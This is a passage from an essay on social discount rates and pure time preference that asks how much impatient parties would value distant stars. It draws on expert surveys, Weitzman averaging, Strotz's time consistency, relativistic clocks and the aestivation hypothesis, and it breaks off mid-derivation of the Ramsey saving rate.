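In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked over 200 academics who had published on social discounting, most of them economists, about the pure rate of time preference. The mean answer was 1.1% a year, the median was 0.5%, and the most common answer was zero. These results do not confirm the IPCC's earlier claim of a broad consensus for a rate at or near zero.

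An earlier version, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2015), reports 180 answers on the pure rate, ranging from zero to 8%, with a standard deviation of 1.47%. The standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a gamma curve matching both has an exponent of only about 0.56. Averaging these experts' discount functions in Weitzman's way would therefore leave demand unbounded even without expansion into space.

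In the same version, 38% of the experts gave a rate between zero and 0.1%. Where an answer falls in that range matters little for a project that lasts a century, but much more for distant stars. If the whole 38% had answered exactly zero, the average weight would never fall below 0.38. If they had all answered 0.1% and everybody else had chosen a higher rate, demand would be bounded, and under cubic growth about 99% of the value would arrive within roughly 10,000 years.

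The low positive answers may reflect a discount for risk, like Stern's 0.1%, rather than impatience. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, quote an economist from the earlier survey who wrote that pure time preference "should probably reflect some catastrophic risk: 0.2% or so".

Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers. Of the 46 they identified as experts in social discounting, 29 responded, but only 14 gave a number for the pure rate. Many were reluctant to reduce the issue to a few parameters. The median of the 14 answers was 0.075%, well below the economists' 0.5%. A constant rate of 0.075% would still put 99% of the value of light-speed expansion within about 13,400 years, so even this low rate implies almost no demand for the year one million.

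Another way to combine opinions is to take the median. Freeman and Groom cite Geoffrey Heal's point that majority voting and several other plausible rules would select it. If a society adopted the economists' median of 0.5% as a constant rate, 99% of the value would arrive within about 2,010 years under cubic growth. Averaging the same economists' discount functions would instead leave the society's demand for the far future unbounded.

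### Objections to averaging

Freeman and Groom object to treating every disagreement about discounting alike. If the economists in Weitzman's survey were all forecasting the same future interest rate, their differences would be errors that partly cancel out, and a large survey would leave little uncertainty about the true rate. Even if the 2,160 answers contained no more information than 12 independent forecasts, the effective rate over 400 years would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method.

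Disagreement about the pure rate is mostly disagreement about values, and no future measurement will show who was right. Some people think there is a correct pure rate and might treat expert opinions as rough estimates of it. A larger survey would then narrow their uncertainty, but doubts too small to matter for ordinary policy still matter a great deal over very long periods. If all of Weitzman's answers were independent forecasts, under Freeman and Groom's formula the effective rate would stay almost flat for centuries but reach zero after about 200,000 years. This happens because the formula approximates the remaining uncertainty with a bell curve, which leaves a minute chance of rates at or below zero. Freeman and Groom did not design the formula for such long periods.

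The economist Christian Gollier raised a more basic problem in 2004. Weitzman averaged present values, but averaging future values gives the opposite result.

Suppose a project costs $1 now and has a guaranteed payoff in 400 years, and the interest rate has an equal chance of being 1% or 7% throughout. If we average the payoff's present values at the two rates, a payoff of $110 is enough to justify the project. If we instead average the sums the dollar would have grown to in the bank, the payoff must be larger than about $720 billion. The effective rate under this second method is 6.8%, and over longer periods it approaches the highest possible rate instead of the lowest, as it does when we average present values.

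Economists have since proposed several solutions to the puzzle. Most of them think something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, although they disagree about why and under what conditions. Their solutions mostly concern who bears the risk and how it affects consumption, so they do not automatically apply to uncertainty about a moral question.

For the pure rate, the puzzle becomes a problem of comparing moral theories. Someone with 90% credence in a 1% rate and 10% in a zero rate can average the two only after putting them on a common scale. The average of 0.1 assumes that a unit of welfare today matters equally on both theories. If instead a unit of welfare in the year one million matters equally on both, then a unit today is worth 10⁴³⁴³ of those later units on the 1% theory, which overwhelms the zero-rate theory's contribution. The person would then discount the year one million almost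 exactly as if they were certain of the 1% rate.

Both scales represent the theories correctly, because each theory only fixes how welfare at one date compares with welfare at another. Using the present as the common point seems natural because the person has to decide now, but someone who thinks dates have no moral importance can hardly give this one a special role in comparing theories. Without a reason to prefer one scale, a small credence in patience might completely determine how much the far future counts or have no effect on it.

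Jamison and Jamison propose a scale that favours neither the present nor the future. They scale each discount function so that its total weight over all time is 1, which turns an exponential function with rate δ into δe^(−δt). They then average these functions and rescale the result so that it starts at 1. One of their reasons is that under simple averaging, a single zero-rate member makes the total infinite, however large the society. On their scale, that member's weight is spread so thinly over an endless future that it has no effect. In the example with 90% and 10%, only the 1% rate remains, and demand is bounded.

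Under this treatment, a zero-rate theory loses all influence precisely because it values every date. The treatment also does not bound demand in every case. Applied to a gamma distribution of rates, it adds exactly 1 to the exponent, raising Weitzman's from 1.8 to 2.8 and Freeman and Groom's from 2.54 to 3.54. Both are still below the 4 that cubic growth requires.

### Fixed shares instead of an average

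One can act under moral uncertainty without a common scale by dividing resources among theories in proportion to one's credence in each. Suppose a foundation's trustees have 90% credence in a pure rate of 1% and 10% credence in a rate of zero. Instead of averaging, they give 90% of its resources to a manager who discounts at 1% and 10% to a manager who is perfectly patient.

The impatient manager's discount function is then e^(−0.01t), without the floor of 0.1, so this manager's demand is bounded again. The impatient manager would sell a claim on stars in the year one million for almost any benefit this century. The patient manager would still want those stars but could offer only a tenth of the foundation's present resources for them.

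Suppose both managers are linear valuers and the foundation has 100 units to spend. Each unit can produce one unit of welfare now or 20 units in the year one million. If the trustees average the theories, the later welfare has a weight of 0.1, so 20 units of it count as much as 2 today, and the trustees should spend all 100 units on the distant future. With fixed shares, the patient manager spends 10 units on the distant future and the impatient manager spends 90 on the present. Increasing the later payoff from 20 units to 20 million changes neither decision.

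That insensitivity is the main drawback of fixed shares. The trustees think there is a 10% chance that the later payoff matters as much as the present, yet no increase in that payoff, short of something like 10⁴³⁴³, would move more than a tenth of the budget. The size of the shares also needs a defence. Matching them to credence is convenient, but having 10% credence in a theory doesn't show that exactly 10% of the money should be spent according to that theory.

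With fixed shares, a group can also have a low collective discount rate while its impatient members keep their bounded demand. Freeman and Groom describe a model by Jouini and colleagues in which people start with given amounts of wealth, have different pure rates, and trade consumption between dates. The market's discount function is an average of the individual discount functions, each weighted by that person's wealth times their pure rate. In the long run, it falls at the lowest rate among them.

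Suppose that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, and that two people have equal wealth and the same expectations about growth, but one has a pure rate of 1% and the other 0.1%. The impatient person at first consumes about 91% of what is available, but by year 1,000 only about 0.1%. The market rate declines because the impatient person has almost stopped buying, even though they still discount later years at 1%.

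## From which date and by which clock the discount runs

Whether the impatient person in that example should regret their trades by year 1,000 depends on the date from which the years are counted, which D(t) does not specify. For very fast minds, travelers on very fast ships and people who sleep for very long periods, it also depends on which clock measures the years.

### A fixed date or a moving present

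A party could count from a fixed calendar date, such as the start of 2027. At a pure rate of 1%, welfare in the year 3000 then has a weight of about 0.00006. People alive in 3000 would have to use the same weight, and so accept that their own happiness matters about 17,000 times less than happiness did in 2027.

With a moving present, people always count from their own time. Those living in 3000 give themselves full weight and apply the 0.00006 to people in about 3973. Here is how evaluators at different dates would weigh welfare in year 1,000, counted from today, at a rate of 1%:

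| Evaluator lives in | Discounting from today's date | Discounting from a moving present |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 (today) | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| Year 500 | 0.000045 | 0.0067 |
| Year 900 | 0.000045 | 0.37 |
| Year 1,000 | 0.000045 | 1 |

Ordinary impatience discounts from the present, so the starting date moves forward as time passes. The same is true of the partiality towards nearer generations that Mogensen discusses, because every generation is nearest to itself. A fixed starting date, such as 2027, is harder to defend ethically, because someone would have to explain why that year is special. But a founder could easily write a fixed date into the charter of a trust.

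If each generation discounts from its own present, its demand extends only a limited time ahead, but every generation that can reach distant stars will want them. People who discount at 1% in the year 999,900 will care a great deal about the year one million, and those alive in that year will want its resources as much as we want ours.

For a party with a constant discount rate, discounting from a fixed date leads to the same choices as discounting from a moving present, among things the party can still affect. The weight on welfare 1,500 years away is the weight at 1,000 years multiplied by the weight at 500 years, so somebody living 1,000 years from now who discounts from today's date shrinks every remaining option by the same factor, and their order stays the same. Such people would think their own lives trivial compared with ours, but they would still take every star within reach, because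 they can't send any of them back to us. They would differ from people with a moving present in how they judge a bargain that their ancestors made.

### Who the party to an agreement is

Suppose a movement whose members all discount at 1% gives up its claim to every star after year 1,000 in return for some benefit today, which pleases its current members. If the movement discounts from a fixed date, its members in year 1,000 will also approve, because they too believe that the people who benefited matter far more than they do. If it discounts from a moving present, its members in year 1,000 will find that they lost the resources of their own time in exchange for something that people enjoyed a thousand years earlier.

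The effect of the sale depends on whether the party to this agreement is the group of people alive today or a doctrine that will have adherents in year 1,000. If it is the people alive today, they give up little that they value, and the sale is complete. But if it is a doctrine that discounts from each generation's own present, one generation has sold what all the later ones will want.

Even a single person faces a version of this problem. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1956) wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared this to a family of brothers in which the oldest decides how to share the yearly income from an estate, and everyone knows that one brother will die each year, the oldest first. The current head might set up an irrevocable trust, or favour the brothers he likes while he still can. Strotz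 meant this as an analogy for one person's changing preferences, but it is an almost literal description of a movement that lasts many generations.

I expect a buyer to care less about the philosophical answer than about who will be able to seize the stars in year 1,000. The consent of today's members is enough if the movement has no members by then, but if it has billions, the buyer needs their consent or a way to stop them.

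### Strotz on consistent plans

Strotz's main question was whether people will carry out their own plans as time passes, even if they learn nothing new and their tastes don't change. He separated two reasons for the weight people give a future pleasure. Someone might give champagne on 26 September more weight because it is his birthday, or less because September is still months away. Only the second reason changes as the date approaches.

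Suppose somebody has a fixed stock of goods to consume over several years. The best plan makes one more unit of consumption equally valuable at every date, after discounting. It therefore depends on the ratios between the weights on different dates, and the person will confirm the plan later only if those ratios stay the same as the dates get closer. In Strotz's example, 1957 must matter as much relative to 1958 when one decides in 1956 as when one decides in 1957. For this to hold for every pair of dates, the weight has to fall by the same proportion each year:

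D′(t)/D(t) = −δ, so D(t) = e^(−δt)

When the discount runs from the present moment, only exponential discounting keeps preferences consistent over time. Any discount function does so when it runs from a fixed calendar date, because the weights don't change as time passes.

This is a problem for the functions that leave the far future valuable. Take 0.1 + 0.9e^(−0.01t), which came from 10% credence in a zero rate. Suppose a reserve of energy can produce 100 units of welfare in year 1,000, or 150 units if it is left until year 1,100. Measured from today, both dates have a weight of about 0.1, so waiting is better. But measured from year 1,000, the weights are 1 and 0.43. Waiting is then worth only about 65 units, so the people of that time will use the reserve immediately, and today's preference for waiting may have no effect.

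Strotz wrote that people can respond by binding their later selves, as with savings plans, or by choosing only among plans that their later selves will follow. He thought people don't bind themselves more often mainly because they face uncertainty and value the freedom to change their minds. Uncertainty is surely a stronger reason over a thousand years than over one.

Groups face this problem even if every member discounts at a constant rate. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) shows that a group whose members have different pure rates can keep to its plans or judge the future in the same way at every date, but it can't do both. To keep to its plans, the group must give its impatient members less influence over time. If one member discounts at 1% and another at 0.1%, and they start with equal influence, the impatient member's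 share must fall to about 0.01% by year 1,000. The group then acts as if it had a fixed starting date.

That seems fair if the same two people live through the whole period, because the impatient one has already enjoyed the early consumption they wanted. It seems much less fair if new people have taken their places. Millner and Heal recommend consistent plans for decisions within a lasting group, but think that fresh evaluation at each date may describe successive generations more realistically.

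### Why a consistent seller may break its promise

Strotz's result might suggest that an exponential discounter can at least be trusted to honour a sale. It can't. Suppose a party with a 1% rate owns a star that will produce 1,000 units of welfare in year 1,000, and a patient buyer offers one unit of welfare today for it. The seller values the star at 0.045 units, so the offer is excellent. Counted from the day of the sale, its options are worth:

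| Plan | Value to the seller |
|---|---|
| Keep the star and refuse the offer | 0.045 |
| Take the payment and hand over the star | 1 |
| Take the payment and later keep the star | 1.045 |

The seller's best plan is to cheat by taking the payment and keeping the star. In year 1,000 this is still the best plan, but keeping the star is now worth 1,000 units to a seller with a moving present. The payment is in the past and the seller can no longer affect it, so it drops out of the comparison. Strotz calls past consumption "historically given". The seller never changes its mind, since it preferred to cheat all along. The obstacle to the sale is enforcement, because a sensible buyer will foresee the theft and refuse to pay.

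A patient seller that cared only about outcomes would face the same temptation if it were paid first. But the impatient party is always the one that wants to be paid first, and distance weakens punishment. If the buyer's nearest fleet is 500 light-years away, news of the theft takes 500 years to reach it, and the fleet takes at least 500 more to arrive. A thief that discounts at 1% a year gives that punishment a weight of 0.000045.

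Discounting from a fixed date doesn't remove the temptation to break a promise, but it could make a sense of honour more effective. Suppose the people of year 1,000 value keeping their promise as much as one undiscounted unit of welfare. If they discount from the original date, they gain only 0.045 units by cheating, so they keep the promise, but if they discount from their own time, they gain 1,000 and break it.

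Today's seller should want to bind its successors to the sale. It receives one unit and loses 0.045 by handing over the star, so it could spend up to about 0.95 units on making the sale binding and still come out ahead. As Strotz put it, "inability to default is the force of the precommitment". Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation could settle some matters before it launches its colony ships, and that these decisions might last after the colonies lose contact, especially if they are self-enforcing. Nobody has shown that this would work for a thousand years, let alone a million.

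### A mind that runs 1,000 times faster

Now suppose the party is a mind running as software, which experiences 1,000 years for every year on the calendar. It discounts at 1% a year and enjoys a steady amount of welfare. Whether those are calendar years or experienced years makes an enormous difference:

| Clock | Half the value by | 99% by | Weight on arriving at the nearest star |
|---|---|---|---|
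| Calendar years | 69 years | 461 years | 0.96 |
| Experienced years | 25 days | about 5½ months | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The last column assumes travel at light speed, which takes a little over four calendar years. If this mind discounts by calendar time, it values nearby stars as much as a human with the same rate does, and it looks ahead 461,000 years of its own experience. If it discounts by experienced time, it doesn't consider any star worth reaching, however fast its ships are. It would need a rate of 0.001% per experienced year to value nearby stars as much as the human does.

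I think the right clock depends on why the mind is impatient. If it dislikes waiting, the discount should run on experienced time, because that is how long the wait feels. If it cares most about people living in its own period of history, the discount should run on calendar time, however fast the mind thinks.

How to measure the amount of welfare is a separate choice. A commenter on the LessWrong post *utilitarianism and relativity realism* prefers to measure it in subjective time. Otherwise, the commenter points out, one could improve a simulated world just by running it more slowly whenever its inhabitants are happy. Someone who measures welfare in subjective time could still discount it by the calendar, and would then want happy simulations to run quickly. At 1% a year, a happy century simulated within one calendar year keeps over 99% of its value, but if the simulation takes 1,000 years,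 the same experiences keep only about 10%.

### A 1,000-light-year voyage in ten years

Fast travel separates the clocks without any change to the mind. If a voyage takes t years by the clocks of the planets at either end, the time on board is

t · √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the ship's speed and c is the speed of light. At 99.995% of light speed, and ignoring the time needed to speed up and slow down, a voyage of 1,000 light-years takes slightly over 1,000 years by planetary clocks but only ten years on board. At a pure rate of 1%, welfare at the destination has a weight of 0.000045 by the first clock and 0.905 by the second.

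A trip to the galactic centre, 26,000 light-years away, would take 260 years by the ship's clock. If the discount ran on that clock, a star there would be worth about 7% as much as the Sun, rather than about 10⁻¹¹³ as much by the clock at home. An impatient party that adopted its travellers' clocks would want much of the galaxy.

For money, Krugman (2010) argues in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, a deliberately silly article with serious reasoning, that a merchant whose cargo travels at nearly the speed of light should calculate interest by the planets' clocks. The merchant could have bought a bond at home instead, and the bond's value when the ship returns doesn't depend on how much the crew has aged.

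*The theory of interstellar trade* (2008), a post on Cowen's economics blog, Marginal Revolution, about Krugman's article, describes how a traveller could use this to become a billionaire by leaving a penny in the bank and taking a very fast trip. At 3% interest, the penny takes about 860 years to grow to a billion dollars, but less than nine years pass on board the ship above. The post describes this as letting people lower their time preference by spending money on fuel. More exactly, the trip shortens their wait without changing how much they dislike waiting.

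Krugman's argument relies on the bond, and nobody can invest welfare, so it doesn't settle which clock to use for pure time preference.

Cowen used relativity to argue against discounting welfare at all. In his example, astronauts leave at almost the speed of light and return millions of years later, having barely aged. Should we refuse them the fuel for a safe landing because their deaths would be so far in the future? At a discount rate of 1% a year, even a million years would reduce the weight of their lives to about 10⁻⁴³⁴³, so saving a drop of fuel today would matter more than saving them. If we do give them the fuel, Cowen asks how they differ from everyone else living at that time.

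Discounting by the astronauts' own clock makes their landing only a few years away, but it doesn't tell us how to discount the deaths of people on the ground whom the ship would also crush. Those people were born in that distant age, so they have no clock that has been running since today. If we discount their deaths by the calendar, the crew's lives count about 10⁴³⁴³ times as much as the lives of people who die in the same crash. If we don't discount their deaths, we have given up discounting for distant people in general. One could still say that the astronauts matter more because they are our contemporaries and perhaps our friends, but that is partiality towards particular people rather than towards early dates.

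I find this example more convincing than Cowen's broader claim that relativity leaves no fact about when "now" is. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, but they agree about what any given clock will show when the ship lands, and a party on Earth can use Earth's clocks. Relativity means that the party has to say why that clock should have any moral importance, but it doesn't make discounting incoherent.

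### Sleeping until the universe cools

The most extreme use of experienced time is the aestivation hypothesis, which Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed as an answer to the Fermi question of why we see no sign of other civilisations. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season, as some animals do. Perhaps some civilisations matured long ago, took control of large regions of space, and are now asleep.

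Computing takes less energy in a colder universe because erasing one bit of information requires at least kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The cosmic background radiation is about 3 degrees above absolute zero and is cooling exponentially. After about 1.4 trillion years, it will have fallen below roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, the permanent minimum that the universe's expansion sets for the temperature of the surroundings.

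This temperature difference accounts for the 10³⁰-fold gain. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that converting the Earth's mass into energy at that late date could power more computation than burning the entire observable universe could now. Starting early would waste energy, since each unit powers exponentially more computation later. The temperature eventually stops falling, however, and after that there is no reason to keep waiting.

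A party that discounts at 1% by the calendar would never wait that long. Sandberg and colleagues answer that an advanced civilisation could probably change its mental speed or hibernate, and that the discount should depend on how long the wait feels. If the sleep feels like an instant, the discount is zero and the reward is still 10³⁰. They add that such a civilisation would miss little by sleeping, because it would already have seen most of what the present universe has to offer.

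This works for beings who go to sleep and later wake up, but less well for a moral theory that discounts everybody's welfare, since most of those who benefit might be new people created after the wait. Risk also builds up over calendar time, even while everyone is asleep. A constant risk of destruction above about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year would cancel the whole gain.

Sandberg and colleagues say that aestivation requires enough coordination to overcome differences in individual time preferences. They expect a civilisation to leave machines on guard while it sleeps, both against invaders and against its own impatient members who want to start early.

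In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the physical argument for waiting. They argue that a civilisation can move the waste from its computing into the many systems around it that are not yet in equilibrium, and that today's temperature does not increase the resources this takes. They conclude that the civilisation has no reason to sleep until it has taken control of and used up all the matter it can reach.

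Their criticism removes this reward, but someone could still sleep through a wait. Suppose somebody discounts at 1% by experienced time and can hibernate safely. If they are offered one unit of welfare today or two in the year one million, they should hibernate and take the two. Their impatience does not limit how far ahead they would want resources, and they would be foolish to sell a distant star at the price a calendar discounter would accept.

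## Arguments for and against giving later welfare less weight

Most moral philosophers who have written on the subject think nobody should discount welfare for its date at all. If they are right, it hardly matters which clock the discount runs on. Economists who defend discounting usually have the next century or two in mind, but a party has almost no use for distant stars only if its weight on later welfare keeps falling for thousands or millions of years. Several of the best arguments for discounting instead support a weight that falls for a few centuries and then levels off.

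### The case for impartiality

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. He made an exception only for the greater uncertainty of effects on later people. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed discounting on a defective "telescopic faculty". In the 1928 paper that introduced the Ramsey rule, Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination.

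Many critics of utilitarianism also reject pure time preference. John Rawls, perhaps the most prominent, saw no grounds for it. Simon Caney argues that living later doesn't make people less deserving or their needs less pressing, so it is no reason to owe them less.

*Energy Policy and the Further Future*, by the philosopher Parfit, considers cases such as escaped radiation killing people long afterwards. He and Cowen later asked readers to imagine learning, just after their twenty-first birthday, that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. Cleopatra lived a little over 2,000 years ago. If she had discounted later deaths at 1% a year, one death in her time would have outweighed about 800 million today. At 1.2%, it would have outweighed the deaths of everyone now alive.

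These ratios count strongly against a constant discount rate, but much less strongly against a weight on later welfare that eventually stops falling. If Cleopatra had given every later life at least 1/500 of the weight of a life in her own time, she still could not have justified the dessert.

Other critics compare time with space. Gregory Kavka argued that people's location in space makes no difference to whether they deserve help, and asked why their location in time should. Cowen adds that in physics we can picture the universe as a four-dimensional block, in which a date is one more coordinate. But some philosophers, notably Frances Kamm, think that physical distance matters morally. Time also differs from space because we can affect only what comes later, and two of the defences of discounting rely on this.

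One could also try to infer δ from people's behaviour. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021), a literature review, distinguishes discount rates based on market prices from those based on ethics. Cowen objects to market-based rates because unborn people can't trade in today's markets. If they could, more resources would go to them. Taken alone, this argument suggests a slightly negative rate for small decisions, although Cowen does not endorse a negative rate overall.

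Ramsey may have been less impartial than his famous sentence suggests. In an essay published posthumously in 1931, he described his picture of the world as drawn in perspective, with humans in the foreground and the stars "as small as three-penny bits". He took the same view of time. The world will cool and everything will die, he wrote, but "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". Beard and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, suggest that he may have adopted the impartial principle in 1928 just to give his argument a coherent moral framework. However, the essay describes Ramsey's own feelings, and he could have felt that way without thinking that everyone else should.

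### What the discounted sum measures

In *Pure time preference in intertemporal welfare economics* (2017), J. Paul Kelleher argues that philosophers have mostly attacked a claim economists need not make. He says they read the discounted sum V as Ramsey did, as a measure of how good an outcome is from no particular point of view. Later economists kept Ramsey's mathematics but not necessarily his utilitarianism, and they may use V to rank options by how much reason a particular society has to choose them.

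Mogensen argues against Caney that people can discount later welfare without thinking that later people matter less in themselves, if they have agent-relative reasons to favour those who live sooner. Agent-relative reasons depend on who is acting. Mogensen, for example, cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that she has a higher moral status or that strangers should share his preference.

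This removes an objection to discounting but doesn't give a reason to discount or support any particular rate. Discounted utilitarianism in the strict sense is a claim about goodness itself, so this doesn't help it, and Caney's objection still applies.

### Partiality towards nearer generations

Mogensen bases his case for discounting on kinship. Ordinary morality lets parents favour their children, their grandchildren less, and each further generation less still. He applies the same idea to humanity as a whole. The next generation are the children of people now alive, and each later generation is more distantly related to us. By kinship he means whatever it is about family relationships that gives people reason to favour one another, which need not be genetic.

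The difficult step is from families to humanity, because most future people will not be related to you or me in particular. Mogensen supports this step with an example in which Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger to both families are drowning. The two mothers can save two of the three, but only by working together. Neither mother alone has reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Everyone now alive might have a similar joint reason to favour the next generation. Mogensen leaves open who belongs to this group and how its reasons bear on its members.

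Parfit dismissed kinship as a basis for standard discounting because he thought special relationships make no difference to how wrong it is to inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies that turning a runaway trolley onto your own child seems much worse than turning it onto a stranger, even if doing so would save five people.

Parfit's other objection was that we owe some concern to complete strangers, and should not give our own descendants less. Mogensen accepts this objection, which rules out a constant discount rate. Discounting at 1.5% for 500 years would be acceptable only if we also valued one of our own people above 1,710 strangers alive today, and he thinks that would take too much "clan loyalty". The objection still applies if "our own people" means all of humanity, which has no strangers. We might have discovered human beings living on other planets, and the fact that we haven't can't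 justify a steeper discount on our descendants. Mogensen thinks it plausible that the weight on their welfare should never fall below 1/500.

Mogensen doesn't say how quickly our extra concern for nearer generations should fall. If it halved with each generation of 25 years, the discount rate would start at about 2.8% a year, but by year 500 the weight on future welfare would have levelled off at almost exactly 1/500. Welfare in the year one million and in the year 1,001,000 would then count equally, which is impossible under any constant discount rate above zero. If a star provided as much welfare each year as the Sun does now, its output from year one million to year one billion would be worth about two million times the Sun's output this year. Mogensen accepts that such a view may demand very great sacrifices from people today.

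Kinship also permits more discounting than it requires. Parents may buy their child an expensive present instead of a cheap one, even when the money saved could have helped children in extreme poverty. This implies that they may weight their own child's welfare hundreds or thousands of times more heavily than a stranger's, but nobody thinks they have to. Mogensen concludes that we must favour nearer generations somewhat and may favour them much more, so most of the discount is optional.

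Discounting by kinship isn't strictly pure time preference, because when a person lives is only a proxy for how closely they are related to us. Grandchildren who hibernated until the year one million would still be our grandchildren, so kinship would give no reason to discount their welfare.

### Nearness in time as a reason for stronger duties

Lloyd (2021) argues in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* that nearness in time itself always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He imagines somebody trapped in a bunker with two missile launchers, only one of which she can stop. One missile will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 people in 70 years. Many people Lloyd has asked think that she should save the smaller town.

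Saving the smaller town requires a discount of only about 0.26% a year. But at that constant rate, one life today would outweigh a billion lives about 8,000 years from now. Lloyd finds such a result extremely implausible, however remote the date.

Ramsey and Pigou would blame the intuition on a failure of imagination. Lloyd replies that 6,000 strangers in 70 years are no harder to picture than 5,000 strangers next week, especially if society hardly changes in between. He also cites surveys suggesting that impatience about one's own life and impatience about public policy have different causes. One study found an inverse relationship between the two kinds of impatience, and another found none.

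He still has to explain why nearness should matter. He proposes that people have special obligations to those with whom they share a moral burden. Each person's "region of moral concern" is all the places and times they could affect without signals travelling backwards in time or faster than light. Your region overlaps more with that of somebody living next week than with that of somebody living in 70 years, because you and the person living next week both still have to worry about the years in between.

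Lloyd can also use this to answer the comparison with space. Anyone you can help is inside your region, and so is everything they could go on to affect. The overlap between your region and theirs is therefore all of theirs, and its size depends on when they live but not where. Two people in danger at the same date have equal claims on you, even if one is much further away.

Lloyd admits he doesn't yet know how to define the degree of overlap, partly because spacetime may have no end. The obvious measure, the share of four-dimensional volume in common, produces hardly any discount. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the region a person can affect has a volume proportional to the fourth power of the time remaining. If the future lasts a billion years, people living 70 years from now share 99.99997% of our region, and people in the year one million share 99.6%. For 70 years to make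 a noticeable difference, the measure would have to count events in the next century far more than later ones, which is the preference Lloyd wants it to justify.

Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that shared burdens create such obligations. In their example, George can rescue either his ex-wife Jane or their daughter Judy from a fire. He shares his duties towards the children with Jane and not with Judy, but he should obviously save Judy. Lloyd avoids this result by counting the burdens that people could have under the laws of physics, instead of those they actually have. Beard and Kaczmarek object that people alive today could have owned slaves, and would then have shared a duty to pay reparations. They find it absurd that this mere possibility should strengthen our ties to one another.

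Even if Lloyd is right about nearness, the weight given to later welfare levels off above zero. Friendship and nationality strengthen duties, but we also have a general duty to save strangers, and Lloyd thinks this duty remains however far in the future they live. His argument doesn't discount the welfare of most animals, since beings without moral duties have no region of moral concern. He would still favour people in the year one million over people in the year 1,001,000, but the difference would be tiny.

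Lloyd gives an example in which the better of two causes depends on where the weight levels off. He takes $3,500 as the cost of saving a life from malaria. On a low estimate, reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology costs $7 for each future life it adds, so $3,500 would add 500 lives. If nearly all of them are in the far future, malaria is the better cause only if the eventual weight is somewhat below 1/500, and Lloyd thinks it might well be. But the $7 figure depends on the expected number of future people. If settling other stars made that number a thousand times larger, the eventual weight would have to be below about 1/500,000 for malaria to be the better cause.

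### Help that can travel only one way

Like Lloyd, Beard and Kaczmarek start from the premise that people alive now can help people in the future, who cannot help them in return, but they use it differently.

Beard and Kaczmarek compare this to a collapsed mine with two shafts, A and B, joined by a passage that people can crawl through only from A to B. Both shafts contain trapped miners who need help equally. You are in A and can help one person. Miners in either shaft can reach those trapped in B, but only miners in A can reach those trapped in A. If everybody cared equally about every trapped miner, those in B would get more help, so Beard and Kaczmarek think you should favour those in A. They agree that everyone counts equally, but take this to mean that each person should receive the same total care, not that each helper should care equally about everyone.

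The number of people who could help also matters. Suppose that either of two miners in one shaft could save a third, while in another shaft 200 miners could each save one of 100 others. If you refuse to help in the first shaft, the other miner has to do it. In the second, 199 people remain, and 99 of them could also refuse without anyone dying. Beard and Kaczmarek think you have a stronger duty to help in the first case.

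Beard and Kaczmarek are also concerned with sharing the work of helping others fairly. A miner climbing out of a shaft could help everyone she passes more easily than people on the surface could, since they would have to climb down, but it would be unfair to leave all the work to her. Early generations are in a similar position, because their investments have longer to grow. They suggest that we need to pay to help later people only when the benefit exceeds what the money would earn at the long-term interest rate.

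In a footnote, they raise the hardest objection to their own view and leave it for future work. If we were confident that later people could help but wouldn't, it is hard to see why their unused ability should reduce our duty. The argument also provides no reason to discount later people's losses when nobody after us can prevent them. For example, if a treaty signed today permanently gave away stars that people could otherwise use in the year one million, nobody born after the signing could undo it.

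Beard and Kaczmarek give no formula. The simplest version would divide the weight on people's welfare by the number of people who could help them, counting everyone who lives between now and then. On one planet with a steady population, that number grows in proportion to time, so the weight falls as 1/t. If a civilisation expands at a constant speed and its population grows with its territory, the number grows with the fourth power of time, so the weight falls as t^(−4). In both cases, the weight falls slightly too slowly to bound demand. Welfare in the year one million would get about 0.1% more weight than welfare in the year 1,001,000 on one planet, and 0.4% more with expansion.

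The interest-rate test is much harder to pass while investments continue to compound. But no investment can earn 3% a year for a million years, and the test becomes easier to pass as returns fall. The test also determines how much people today must fund, which doesn't show that later people's welfare is worth less.

Another argument in Beard and Kaczmarek's survey would limit demand for the far future much more tightly. Dasgupta imagines that we can either give somebody 50 more happy years or let them die and create a new person who will have 50 equally happy years. Many people think we have more reason to save the existing person. On the most extreme version of this view, people who don't exist yet count for nothing. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that someone who believes this should discount at the death rate, which was about 0.8% a year in 2021. More exactly, the weight would reach zero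 once everyone now alive had died, perhaps 120 years from now. But this again is a view about who counts, so anyone alive today who hibernated until the year one million would keep their full weight.

### Whether impartiality demands too much saving

Many economists defend discounting on the grounds that impartiality would demand too much of people today. Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment open only to the first generation, in which each unit it gives up provides a small benefit every year forever. If δ is zero, the benefits to infinitely many generations outweigh any finite loss, so the first generation should keep investing until it has almost nothing left. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

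In the 1960s, the economist Tjalling Koopmans described a more extreme problem. If unused resources grow, and twice the consumption is always twice as good, an impartial planner would never consume anything, because waiting another year would always be better.

The Ramsey rule shows how much saving impartiality requires in less extreme cases. Suppose capital always earns a return of r. The rule, r = δ + ηg, then says that consumption should grow at the rate (r − δ)/η. For this to continue, capital has to grow at the same rate, so the share of income that people must save is

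s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

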